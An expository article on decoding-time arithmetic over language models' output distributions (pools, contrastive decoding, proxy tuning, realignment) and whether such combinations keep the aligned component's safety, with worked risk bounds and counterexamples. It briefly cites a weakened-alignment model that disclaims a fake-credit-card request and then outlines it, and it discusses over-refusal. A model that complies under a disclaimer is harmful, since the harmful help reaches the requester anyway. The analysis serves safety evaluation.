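# Does arithmetic on output distributions preserve the alignment of the component models?

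## Combining language models by their next-token probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, and a program writes by choosing one token after another. Because these probabilities are numbers, a program can run two or more models on the same text, add, subtract or average their probabilities, and use the result to choose the next token. Researchers have used this arithmetic to make text less toxic, to apply the effects of a small model's training to a large one, and to strengthen or weaken the effects of training after it is finished. Often one of the models is aligned, meaning it has been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and another has had no such training. It is not obvious from the formula alone which of the two the combination will resemble.

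### From logits to text

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token $v$ in its vocabulary a model computes a raw score $z(v)$, the logit. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total (the softmax function) gives the next-token distribution:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the next-token probabilities, because the constant cancels in the softmax. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

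*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the process with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example distribution puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it samples, it picks at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "that" 8% of the time. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token, which here is "all". Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, or divide the logits by a number called the temperature before sampling. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and a temperature near 0 approaches greedy decoding.

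A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which has been trained further, answers in a full sentence, adds Bush's dates in office and stops. Further training usually starts with example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of answers, and a second model is trained to predict their preferences. The language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Such training also teaches models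 to refuse dangerous requests, though base models sometimes refuse too.

### Why combine outputs at all

Unlike retraining, arithmetic on a model's outputs doesn't require access to its weights, the numbers inside the network, which companies often keep private. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents proxy tuning partly as a way for outsiders to customise a model whose owner publishes its logits. But owners publish less than the full method needs. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5, for example, returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, so the experiment on that model could only reweight the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question.

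The other common reason for combining models is to reduce the computation needed for training. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a group with the resources to train the 7-billion-parameter version of a model called Falcon but not the 180-billion-parameter version. Its method takes one pass through the large model and two through small ones for every token, so the relative overhead shrinks as the large model grows. This advantage disappears when the components are the same size. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) blends a model with its own earlier version. This doubles decoding time and memory, but it allows the strength of alignment to be set for each user or task without retraining. (Tianlin Liu is the first author of this method, DeRa, while Alisa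 Liu is the first author of proxy tuning and its ancestor, DExperts.) *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra decoding time and memory by training a single model to imitate the blend.

Some methods now combine models' logits specifically to improve safety. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several under the heading of safe decoding. In these methods, the small model provides the safety policy while the large model generates most of the text.

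### The operations and their formulas

Model $i$ gives token $v$ the next-token probability $p_i(v)$ and the logit $z_i(v)$. All the models read the same text and share one vocabulary. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so we get probabilities by computing the right-hand side for each token and dividing by the sum over all tokens.

| Operation | Next-token distribution | Weights on the logits |
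|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(v)$ | none; the weights $w_i \ge 0$ apply to probabilities and sum to 1 |
| Product of experts | $\propto \prod_i p_i(v)^{w_i}$ | all positive |
| Contrastive decoding | $\propto p_E(v)^{1+\beta}\,/\,p_A(v)^{\beta}$, for tokens that pass a cut-off | $1+\beta$ and $-\beta$ |
| Offset | $\propto p_L(v)\left(p_{+}(v)/p_{-}(v)\right)^{\alpha}$ | $1$, $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ |
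| Interpolation or extrapolation | $\propto p_{\text{ref}}(v)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{\text{al}}(v)^{\lambda}$ | $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ |

The linear pool, or mixture, is a weighted average of probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to Stone in 1961 or even to Laplace. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes it as the conventional way to combine language models. Sampling a token from the mixture is equivalent to picking one model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and sampling the token from that model.

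Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, multiplied the distributions instead and renormalised, with every weight equal to 1. He describes the result as what you get if each model draws independently and they all draw again until the draws agree. When the weights sum to 1, the product is called a logarithmic pool, or geometric pooling in Dietrich and List's terms. They argue that it suits people whose opinions rest on shared information, while the product with every weight equal to 1 suits people who each hold private evidence.

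Contrastive decoding gives positive weight to the logits of the expert $E$ and negative weight to those of a worse model, the anti-expert $A$. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) calls the worse model the amateur and uses weights of 1 and −1. The form in the table appears in later work such as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026). The cut-off keeps only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least some fraction of the top token's probability, a tenth in Li and colleagues' experiments. Without it, a nonsensical token could score highest because its probability is even lower under the anti-expert than under the expert.

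*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) offsets the logits of a model $L$ by adding an expert's logits and subtracting an anti-expert's, both multiplied by $\alpha$. In proxy tuning, the expert is a small aligned model and the anti-expert is the same model before alignment, so the difference between them is the change that alignment training made to the small model's logits. Mitchell and colleagues call this difference the "behavior delta", and their emulated fine-tuning uses the same formula with $\alpha = 1$.

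Interpolation and extrapolation need only two versions of one model, a reference version and an aligned one. The formula returns the reference model at $\lambda = 0$ and the aligned model at $\lambda = 1$. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the alignment, and values above 1 exaggerate it. Liu and colleagues tested DeRa with $\lambda$ up to 10.

Every row of the table except the first is a weighted sum of logits. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives $\log p_i(v) = z_i(v) - C_i$, where $C_i$ is the same for every token. Raising a distribution to a power therefore multiplies its logits by that power, multiplying distributions adds their logits, and normalising discards the constants:

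$$\prod_i p_i(v)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, z_i(v)\Big)$$

*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) works this out for the offset. The linear pool can't be written in this form because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms.

So the methods differ in the signs and sizes of their weights, and they overlap more than their names suggest. Extrapolation with $\lambda = 1 + \beta$ is contrastive decoding without the cut-off, using the reference model as the anti-expert. Proxy tuning at $\alpha = 1$ computes $z_L + (z_{+} - z_{-})$, which adds the effect of a small model's training to a large model. Liu and colleagues point out that the same sum can be regrouped as $z_{+} + (z_L - z_{-})$, which adjusts a small aligned model towards the knowledge of a large one. The arithmetic therefore doesn't determine which model is being adjusted.

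*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the linear pool and the product in one family of generalised means. The most important difference it notes for safety is that the product gives an output zero probability if any component does, while the linear pool gives an output some probability if any component with positive weight does. The paper also stresses that programs normalise after every token, whereas the theory often normalises once over whole answers, and that the results can differ noticeably.

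### A three-token example

Suppose someone asks for help with a crime, and the first token of the reply can only be "Sorry", which opens a refusal, "Sure", which opens a harmful answer, or "The", which could open any kind of reply. The numbers below are invented, and both pools give each model a weight of one half.

| Token | Aligned model | Base model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product, weights 1 and 1 |
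|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.847 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.1875 | 0.076 |
| "The" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1875 | 0.076 |

The linear pool averages the two models' probabilities, so the base model in effect chooses the token half the time, and "Sure" ends up at 0.41. The logarithmic pool multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token and takes the square root, which gives 0.3, 0.09 and 0.09. Dividing these by their sum, 0.48, gives the column. The full product omits the square root, so its values before normalization are 0.09, 0.0081 and 0.0081, which sum to 0.1062. In Hinton's picture, the two models draw tokens independently and match about one time in ten, and 85% of those matches are "Sorry".

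Multiplying the distributions keeps the probability of "Sure" far lower than averaging does, but none of the three combinations returns it to the aligned model's 0.01. The full product looks safest here partly because its weights sum to 2. This makes it equivalent to the logarithmic pool with every logit doubled, or with a temperature of one half, which raises the probability of whichever token is already most likely. If that token had been "Sure", the doubling would have made "Sure" more likely. The logarithmic pool also doubles the probability of "The", which both models put at 0.09. Because the models assign different probabilities to the other two tokens, multiplication shrinks their combined share, and normalising then raises the share of "The".

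All three combinations output "Sorry" under greedy decoding, so a safety test that uses it would not distinguish them. Sampling from the linear pool, however, would start a harmful answer 40% of the time.

### Preserving the level and preserving the shift

"Preserving alignment" can mean two things. A combination preserves the level if it is about as safe or honest as the aligned component, which in the example would mean keeping the probability of "Sure" near 0.01. It preserves the shift if it changes another model's odds by the same factor by which training changed the small model's odds.

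An offset can preserve the shift produced by training without reproducing the aligned model's level. Let the aligned model in the table be the small expert and the other model the small anti-expert. Training moved the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" from 8.1 to 1 down to 1 to 90, a factor of 729. Now take a large base model that gives "Sorry" 0.01, "Sure" 0.81 and "The" 0.18, so that its odds start at 81 to 1. An offset with $\alpha = 1$ divides these odds by the same 729, giving 1 to 9. This preserves the shift exactly, but "Sure" now has a probability of 0.036, more than three times the small expert's figure, because the large model started with higher odds of "Sure" than the small anti-expert. Conversely, if the large model had already been as cautious as the small expert, a combination that left it unchanged would match the level without carrying over any of the shift.

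Both senses are necessary because the methods offer different guarantees. In a pool, the aligned model's own behaviour is at stake, and the concern is how much the other models dilute its safety. An offset uses the aligned model only to measure a change. The formula guarantees that change at each token, but not the resulting level of safety, which is what matters to whoever deploys the system.

### How researchers measure safety and honesty

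Theory speaks of risk, the probability that a distribution gives to a fixed set of unsafe outputs. Experiments use stand-ins for it.

The usual stand-in for toxicity is an automatic classifier's score. In the DExperts tests, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 innocuous prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated 25 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective API. They reported the average of the worst score per prompt and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For plain GPT-2 that share was 52%, which is about what 25 tries would produce if each continuation had a 3% chance of reaching that score, equal across prompts. The weakness of this test is the classifier. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such classifiers are far from accurate, in part because they rely on spurious features of the text, and they added human ratings for that reason. The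 proxy tuning experiments instead used ToxiGen, which gives the model a list of hateful statements and checks whether it adds another. The directly tuned Llama 2 models of all three sizes scored 0.0% toxic on ToxiGen, so the test cannot rank one safe model against another.

Refusal rates measure how often a model declines harmful requests, but they are inaccurate when an answer both objects to a request and complies with it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which DeRa, at $\lambda = 1/6$, responds to a question about making a fake credit card. The model says it does not condone crime, then gives a general overview of how to make the card. A scorer based on disapproving phrases would count this answer as a refusal.

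A model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate, so we also need to measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests. The weakness of this measure is that somebody has to decide which alarming-sounding requests are harmless. Results on other tests can also hint at over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues raised the strength of proxy tuning from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of informative answers peaked at a strength of 0.4, perhaps, they suggest, because heavier tuning makes a model more inclined to decline.

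That test was TruthfulQA, the usual stand-in for honesty. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and it has a multiple-choice form and an open-ended form that scores answers for being both true and informative. The two forms can rank models differently. Among 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the directly tuned one scored higher than the proxy-tuned one on multiple choice (68.3 to 59.2) but lower on open-ended answers (79.6 to 85.1). Strictly speaking, neither form measures honesty, since a model can be sincerely wrong, or answer a trick question correctly while misleading its user about something else.

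## What probability theory predicts

A program that combines models does so once per token, but the main results are easier to see for a single choice. Suppose that every model picks one output $y$ from the same finite list, which could be a vocabulary of tokens or a set of complete answers, and let $U$ be the unsafe outputs on that list. The risk of model $i$ is the total probability it gives them:

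$$r_i = \sum_{y \in U} p_i(y)$$

If we know the components' risks, how much do we know about the risk of the combination? For a linear pool, we know it exactly. For a logarithmic pool or an offset, we may know very little. (All of this assumes one normalisation over the whole list, not one after every token.)

### Linear pools average the risk

Adding up the pooled probabilities of the unsafe outputs gives

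$$r_{\text{lin}} = \sum_{y \in U} \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

The risk of a linear pool is the weighted average of its components' risks, so it can't exceed the risk of the worst component. It doesn't depend on how the models divide their probability among the safe outputs.

This is weak protection if one component is much worse than the others. If an aligned model has a risk of 0.1% and a base model has a risk of 60%, giving the base model a weight of one tenth produces a pool with a risk of 6.1%, about sixty times the aligned model's. To keep the pool's risk within twice the aligned model's, the base model's weight would have to stay below 0.17%, which leaves hardly any reason to include it.

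### Logarithmic pools depend on overlap

A logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities and then divides by a normalising sum $Z$:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

We can bound its risk with Hölder's inequality, which concerns several lists of non-negative numbers $a_i(y)$ and positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\sum_y \prod_i a_i(y)^{w_i} \;\le\; \prod_i \Big(\sum_y a_i(y)\Big)^{w_i}$$

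To see why it holds, rescale each list so that it sums to 1. At every position the weighted geometric mean is at most the weighted average, and the weighted averages add up to exactly 1. Applying the inequality to the unsafe outputs alone gives

$$r_{\log} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{y \in U}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i r_i^{\,w_i}$$

The risk is at most the weighted geometric mean of the component risks, divided by $Z$. For the two models above, with equal weights, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 60% is about 2.4%. If $Z$ is 0.5, the bound is 4.9%, which is far below the equal-weight linear pool's 30% but still nearly fifty times the aligned model's risk.

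Applying the same inequality to the whole list shows that $Z$ is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the components are identical. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the pool in a way that makes the meaning of $Z$ clearer. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another: $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$. For any distribution $q$,

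$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \log Z$$

The left-hand side is the total divergence of $q$ from the components. It is smallest when $q$ is the logarithmic pool $p$, where it equals $-\log Z$. A small $Z$ therefore means that no distribution is close to all the components.

The linear pool minimises the same divergence with its arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|q)$. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_i)$ is large when $q$ puts probability where a component puts almost none, so the logarithmic pool tends to give such outputs little probability. $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|q)$ is large when $q$ gives almost no probability to something that a component makes likely, so the linear pool gives some probability to every output that any component does.

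### Two models at 1% risk can make a pool at 33%

Dividing by $Z$ can make a logarithmic pool riskier than every one of its components. Suppose two models choose among two harmless answers and one harmful one. Each model chooses the harmful answer 1% of the time, and they prefer different harmless answers.

| Output | Model A | Model B | Square root of the product | Equal-weight logarithmic pool |
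|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer 1 | 0.9899 | 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 0.333 |
| Harmless answer 2 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.00995 | 0.333 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.334 |

The fourth column sums to 0.0299, which is $Z$, and dividing by it raises the risk from 1% to 33%. A linear pool of the same two models would have a risk of exactly 1%. If we replace 0.0001 with $10^{-8}$, the risk after dividing by the new $Z$ is 98%. Nonzero component risks alone therefore give no useful upper bound on the risk of this kind of pool.

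Pooling can also reduce risk. Suppose both models give the same harmless answer a probability of 99% and split the remaining 1% between two harmful answers. One model puts 0.99% on the first and 0.01% on the second, and the other model does the reverse. Because the models disagree about which harmful answer is likely, the pooled probability of a harmful answer falls from 1% to 0.2%.

An exact formula covers both cases. Let $C_U$ be the overlap among unsafe outputs: rescale each component's probabilities for them to sum to 1, then take the weighted geometric mean for each output and add up the results. Let $C_S$ be the same thing for the safe outputs. Then

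$$\frac{r_{\log}}{1-r_{\log}} = \frac{C_U}{C_S}\prod_i \left(\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

In the table, the models' distributions over harmful answers are identical ($C_U = 1$), while their distributions over harmless answers barely overlap ($C_S \approx 0.02$). This difference multiplies the odds of harm by about fifty, from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 2.

Something like the bad case could plausibly happen in decoding. Two aligned models might both refuse a request, one beginning with "Sorry" and the other with "I", while a harmful answer from either would begin with "Sure". How often real models disagree this sharply is an empirical matter, and the numbers in the table are extreme. (Consensus sampling, a more recent method, instead accepts an output according to the average of the smallest probabilities that the models give it, and abstains when the models overlap too little.)

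### What the study of expert opinion adds

Long before anyone applied these formulas to language models, statisticians and philosophers studied them as ways to merge the probability judgements of several experts. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the proposed solutions and includes an annotated bibliography. Some results from this field explain why logarithmic pools behave so differently from linear ones.

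The most relevant result is a theorem that Dietrich and List credit to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only pooling rules with two properties. First, when all the experts hold the same opinion, the rule returns that opinion. Second, the pooled probability of any event depends only on the probabilities that the experts give to that event. Logarithmic pools have the first property, so they lack the second, except in the trivial case where one expert has all the weight. They lack it because of the renormalising step, which Dietrich and List say "introduces a holistic element". So no formula could give a logarithmic pool's risk from the component risks alone.

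Mennen considers this a serious defect. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts who each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes, A, B and C, and 25% to each of the others. If we ask only about A, the experts' odds are 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3, and averaging the log odds gives A a probability of 32.5%. If we pool over all three outcomes and normalise, A gets a probability of one third. In a comment, Mennen adds that splitting "not A" into B and C can only raise the pooled probability of A. This follows from the formula above, where $C_S$ can't exceed 1.

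A second post, *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, attributes the mismatch to the merging of B and C. Mennen replied that the whole difference comes from the experts' different beliefs about what happens if A doesn't. Mennen's diagnosis seems right here, since two models can assign the same probability to harmful output and still produce a risky pool because they distribute the remaining probability differently. This doesn't settle which pooling rule to use, because a rule that keeps the pool's risk no higher than the components' average may still leave that risk very high when one component is unsafe.

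The main argument for logarithmic pools is that they handle new evidence consistently. Suppose some evidence multiplies the probability of each outcome by a known factor, as in Bayes' rule. With a logarithmic pool, updating every expert and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating. This property, called external Bayesianity, holds because each expert contributes the factor raised to that expert's weight, and the weights sum to 1. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only formula of its kind with this property. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, later described the full class of pools that have it. Dietrich and List note that this class includes pools whose weights vary with the opinions.

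For language models, the "evidence" could be a filter that divides the probability of every unsafe output by 100. A logarithmic pool gives the same result whether we filter each component or filter the pool. But alignment training changes only one component. If the aligned model has weight $w$, the pool raises training's effect on the odds to the power $w$. In the three-token example earlier, training divided the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" by 729. The equal-weight pool divides the base model's odds by only 27, the square root of 729, taking them from 8.1 to 0.3. A logarithmic pool of a base model and its aligned version therefore preserves a fraction of the shift in log odds equal to the aligned model's weight.

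The full product, with weights of 1 and 1, avoids this loss, but it also amplifies whatever the components agree on, because it doubles the logits they share. With two outcomes, two models at 10% risk combine to 1.2%, and two models at 90% combine to 98.8%. Language models trained on much the same text have little of the separate evidence that would justify this, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the product implies.

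### A veto requires an exact zero

A logarithmic pool would preserve safety perfectly in one case, if an aligned component gave zero probability to every unsafe output. A zero from one component makes the whole product zero, which Lee and colleagues call the veto effect. The pool would therefore be safe however dangerous the other components were and however small the aligned model's weight.

But apart from rounding in the computer, a softmax gives every token a positive probability, because exponentiating any finite logit gives a positive number. The veto is therefore only partial, and pooling weakens it. If the aligned model gives a harmful answer a probability of one in a million and the base model gives it one half, the equal-weight product is about 0.0007 before normalising. That is already about 700 times the aligned model's probability, and dividing by $Z$ raises it further.

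Repeated sampling can produce answers that have these small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 sampled answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy answer was harmful on 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer among the 10,000. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest figures of the five models, 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the answers. With this many samples, even a small error rate would produce some false alarms, so the percentages may be too high.

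A program can set probabilities to exactly zero by keeping only each model's most probable tokens before multiplying. This excludes every token outside the aligned model's shortlist, including harmless ones that only the other model rates as probable. If the shortlists have no token in common, every product is zero and the result cannot be normalised. Dietrich and List restrict geometric pooling to distributions without zeros for the same reason.

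### Offsets multiply odds

The Hölder bound needs positive weights, so it doesn't apply to an offset, which subtracts the anti-expert's logits. With only two outcomes, harmful and harmless, we can calculate the result exactly. Write $O = r/(1-r)$ for the odds of harm. The offset formula multiplies the large base model's probability for each outcome by the ratio of the expert's to the anti-expert's. Dividing the result for "harmful" by the result for "harmless" cancels the normalising sum and leaves

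$$O_{\text{combined}} = O_L \times \frac{O_+}{O_-}$$

Here $L$ is the large base model, $+$ is the small aligned model (the expert), and $-$ is the small base model (the anti-expert). For a strength of $\alpha$, we raise the ratio to the power $\alpha$.

| Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 1% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 2% | 1% | 43% |

In the first row the odds are 1.5 for the large base model, 0.25 for the small base model and 1/99 for the small aligned model. Training divided the small model's odds by about 25, and dividing 1.5 by the same number gives 0.061, or a risk of 5.7%. The second row differs only in that the small base model was already fairly safe, so training only halved its odds. Halving the large model's odds leaves a risk of 43%.

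The small aligned model is equally safe in both rows, so testing it wouldn't reveal the difference, which arises because a small pair can't transfer suppression that it didn't need to learn. Rearranging the formula as $O_+ \times (O_L/O_-)$ shows that the combination's odds of harm are the small aligned model's odds multiplied by the ratio of the large base model's odds to the small base model's. That ratio is 6 in the first row and 73.5 in the second.

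This could be a problem where causing harm takes skill. A small base model might score as safe on a test of dangerous chemistry because it doesn't know any, in which case alignment training has little to suppress. A large model that does know the chemistry then gets almost no protection from the offset. In the second row, raising the strength to $\alpha \approx 4.6$ would bring the calculated risk down to 5.7%, but it would also multiply every other difference between the two small models by 4.6, including those unrelated to safety.

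The odds rule is exact only for two outcomes. With more outcomes, the result also depends on which harmful answers the training suppressed. This invented example has the same total risks as the first row above (60%, 20% and 1%).

| Output | Small base | Small aligned | Factor from training | Large base | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude harmful answer | 0.199 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
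| Skilled harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Harmless answer | 0.800 | 0.990 | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.495 |

The rule predicts a risk of 5.7%, but the actual risk is about 50%. Almost all of the small model's harmful answers were crude, so its training suppressed crude answers. Most of the large model's harmful answers are skilled, and the small model's training did not suppress those.

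*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* describes the same problem for Bayes' rule. If two of three outcomes are merged, the update factor for the merged outcome is the average of their separate factors weighted by the prior, so an update over three outcomes has no fixed equivalent over two. An offset has the form of such an update, with the large base model as the prior. The rule $O_+/O_-$ weights the factors by the small base model's mix of outputs, but the correct weights come from the large base model's mix. The rule can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. It would overestimate the risk if the large model's harmful answers were the ones that training suppressed most.

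The two-outcome rule helps explain offsets but is a poor way to certify one. It should be most accurate when the two base models produce the same kinds of harm at different rates.

### Who gains from pooling

Lee and colleagues ask a different question about pools: when are the components better off together? They treat each distribution as an agent and read its probabilities as preferences, so that an agent favours the outcomes it makes likely. An agent's welfare from outcome $y$ is $\log p_i(y)$. They choose this measure because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. An agent gains from joining a pool $p$ if its expected welfare is higher when the pool chooses the outcome than when the agent does:

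$$\Delta_i = \sum_y p(y)\log p_i(y) - \sum_y p_i(y)\log p_i(y) = H(p_i) - H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out. An agent gains when the pool is more concentrated than the agent's own distribution but still close enough to it. The definition doesn't refer to safety, so an agent that strongly favours harmful answers has high welfare when the pool produces them. Any agent's welfare is greatest if the pool always returns that agent's most probable output.

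With two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't make one agent better off without making the other worse off. If agent $i$ gives the first outcome probability $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, the gain simplifies to

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

The pooled odds are a weighted geometric mean of the agents' odds, so $x$ lies strictly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If both agents favour the same outcome, the pool moves one towards certainty and the other away from it, so one gains and one loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

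Whether a model gains or loses from pooling has little to do with safety, as the risks from the previous examples show. Pooling an aligned model at 1% risk with a base model at 20%, with equal weights, gives a risk of 4.8%. The aligned model loses, while the base model gains because it also favours the harmless outcome, which the pool picks more often. With a base model at 60%, the pool's risk is 11% and both models lose, even though the pool is much safer than the base model.

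Linear pools can't benefit everyone either, however many outcomes there are. The proof sums the agents' gains, weighted by the pool weights. Averaging different distributions always produces one with more entropy than the components have on average, so the entropy terms sum to less than zero. The KL terms can only lower the total, so at least one agent must lose. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen agent decides everything and an agent with different preferences can lose a lot.

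With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can make every agent strictly better off. In Lee and colleagues' construction, all the agents strongly favour one shared outcome, and each has a different second choice that the others almost rule out. For example, two agents could have the distributions (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). Their equal-weight pool is about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011). Multiplication reduces each agent's second choice from 0.1 to about 0.011, and each agent's expected log-probability rises from −0.33 under its own distribution to −0.20 under the pool. The construction can be adapted to any weights, as long as no agent has all the weight.

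Pooling can lower or raise the risk of a harmful answer, depending on the shared outcome. If the shared outcome is a refusal and the second choices are harmful, pooling cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. If the shared outcome is a harmful answer and the second choices are refusals, pooling raises the risk from 90% to 98%. Both agents gain by the same amount in either case.

For some groups, no choice of positive weights benefits every member. Lee and colleagues give the example of a set of agents that are each nearly certain of a different outcome. The two models in the 33% counterexample are similar, since each strongly prefers a different harmless answer. Pooling them lowers each one's expected log-probability from −0.06 to −4.6. Low overlap causes both the loss of welfare and the loss of safety here, but the earlier examples show that the two losses don't always occur together.

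Another theorem shows that when an agent is itself a logarithmic pool of subagents, a larger pool can benefit the agent without benefiting all of its subagents. Replacing the agent with its subagents leaves the larger pool unchanged if their weights add up to the agent's weight. The proof takes an agent that gains from a pool and splits it into two subagents. One gives some outcome almost no probability, and the other compensates so that the two still pool to the original agent. The larger pool's probability for that outcome stays the same, so as the first subagent's probability for it approaches zero, that subagent's KL term grows without limit and its gain turns negative.

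The mathematician chooses how to split a model into parts, so this result does not show that some cautious part of an aligned model could lose out while the model does well in a pool. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution without zeros can be written as a logarithmic pool of as many different components as we like. Even when every component benefits from a pool, we can split one of them so that some part does not benefit, without changing the pool's output. Whether every component benefits therefore depends on how we divide the pool, and a user who sees only the output cannot detect it.

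These theorems also assume non-negative weights that sum to 1. They cover linear and logarithmic pools and blends of a base model with its aligned version, but not offsets, contrastive decoding or extrapolation, which all use negative weights.

### The Waluigi theorem

Lee and colleagues also use this framework to model the Waluigi effect, the informal observation that training a model to have a good trait can make it easier to prompt into the opposite one. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. In their account, a trained model is a logarithmic pool of personas, and Luigi is the persona the developers want.

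Each persona has a log-profile, $v_i(y) = \log p_i(y) - \sum_u p(u)\log p_i(u)$, which is positive when the persona gives $y$ a higher log-probability than its average under $p$. The inner product $\langle f, g\rangle = \sum_y p(y) f(y) g(y)$ compares two profiles, and $\|f\| = \sqrt{\langle f, f\rangle}$ measures the size of one. A persona is anti-aligned if its profile has a negative inner product with Luigi's, so that it tends to favour what Luigi disfavours, and aligned otherwise. Small changes $\Delta w_i$ in the weights change the log-probability of $y$ under the pool by about $\sum_i \Delta w_i\, v_i(y)$.

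Now suppose that Luigi's weight rises by $\delta$ but the pool hardly changes, so that the change in log-probabilities has a size of at most $\varepsilon$. Something must be cancelling Luigi's extra influence. Write $v$ for Luigi's profile and $\rho$ for the error of the approximation. The theorem says that

$$\sum_{\text{anti-aligned}} (\Delta w_i)^+\,|\langle v_i, v\rangle| \;\ge\; \delta\|v\|^2 - (\varepsilon + \|\rho\|)\,\|v\| - \sum_{\text{aligned}} (\Delta w_j)^-\,\langle v_j, v\rangle$$

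where $(\Delta w)^+$ is the size of an increase and $(\Delta w)^-$ the size of a decrease. In words, either anti-aligned personas gain weight or aligned personas lose it.

The paper's main version of the result also assumes that there is only one anti-aligned persona, Waluigi, and that no aligned persona loses weight. Waluigi's weight must then rise if $\varepsilon + \|\rho\|$ is less than $\delta\|v\|$. Taken literally, these conditions contradict each other. The weights sum to 1, so if Luigi's weight rises and no aligned persona's weight falls, Waluigi's weight has to fall.

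The result can be made to hold by taking the weight from a neutral persona, whose inner product with Luigi is zero. For example, if Luigi refuses 90% of the time, Waluigi 10% and a neutral persona 50%, a pool with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 refuses half the time. Changing the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 strengthens both Luigi and Waluigi, and the pool still refuses half the time.

As the example shows, Waluigi's weight can rise without the risk rising. The theorem assumes that the pool's output barely changes, so its risk barely changes either. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for this assumption. Fine-tuning often includes a KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and a pool that benefits all its components can still be divided into components that all benefit after a small enough change. But developers usually align a model to change its behaviour. If training divides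 the odds of harm by a large factor, $\varepsilon$ is no longer small and the theorem no longer implies that any Waluigi's weight rises.

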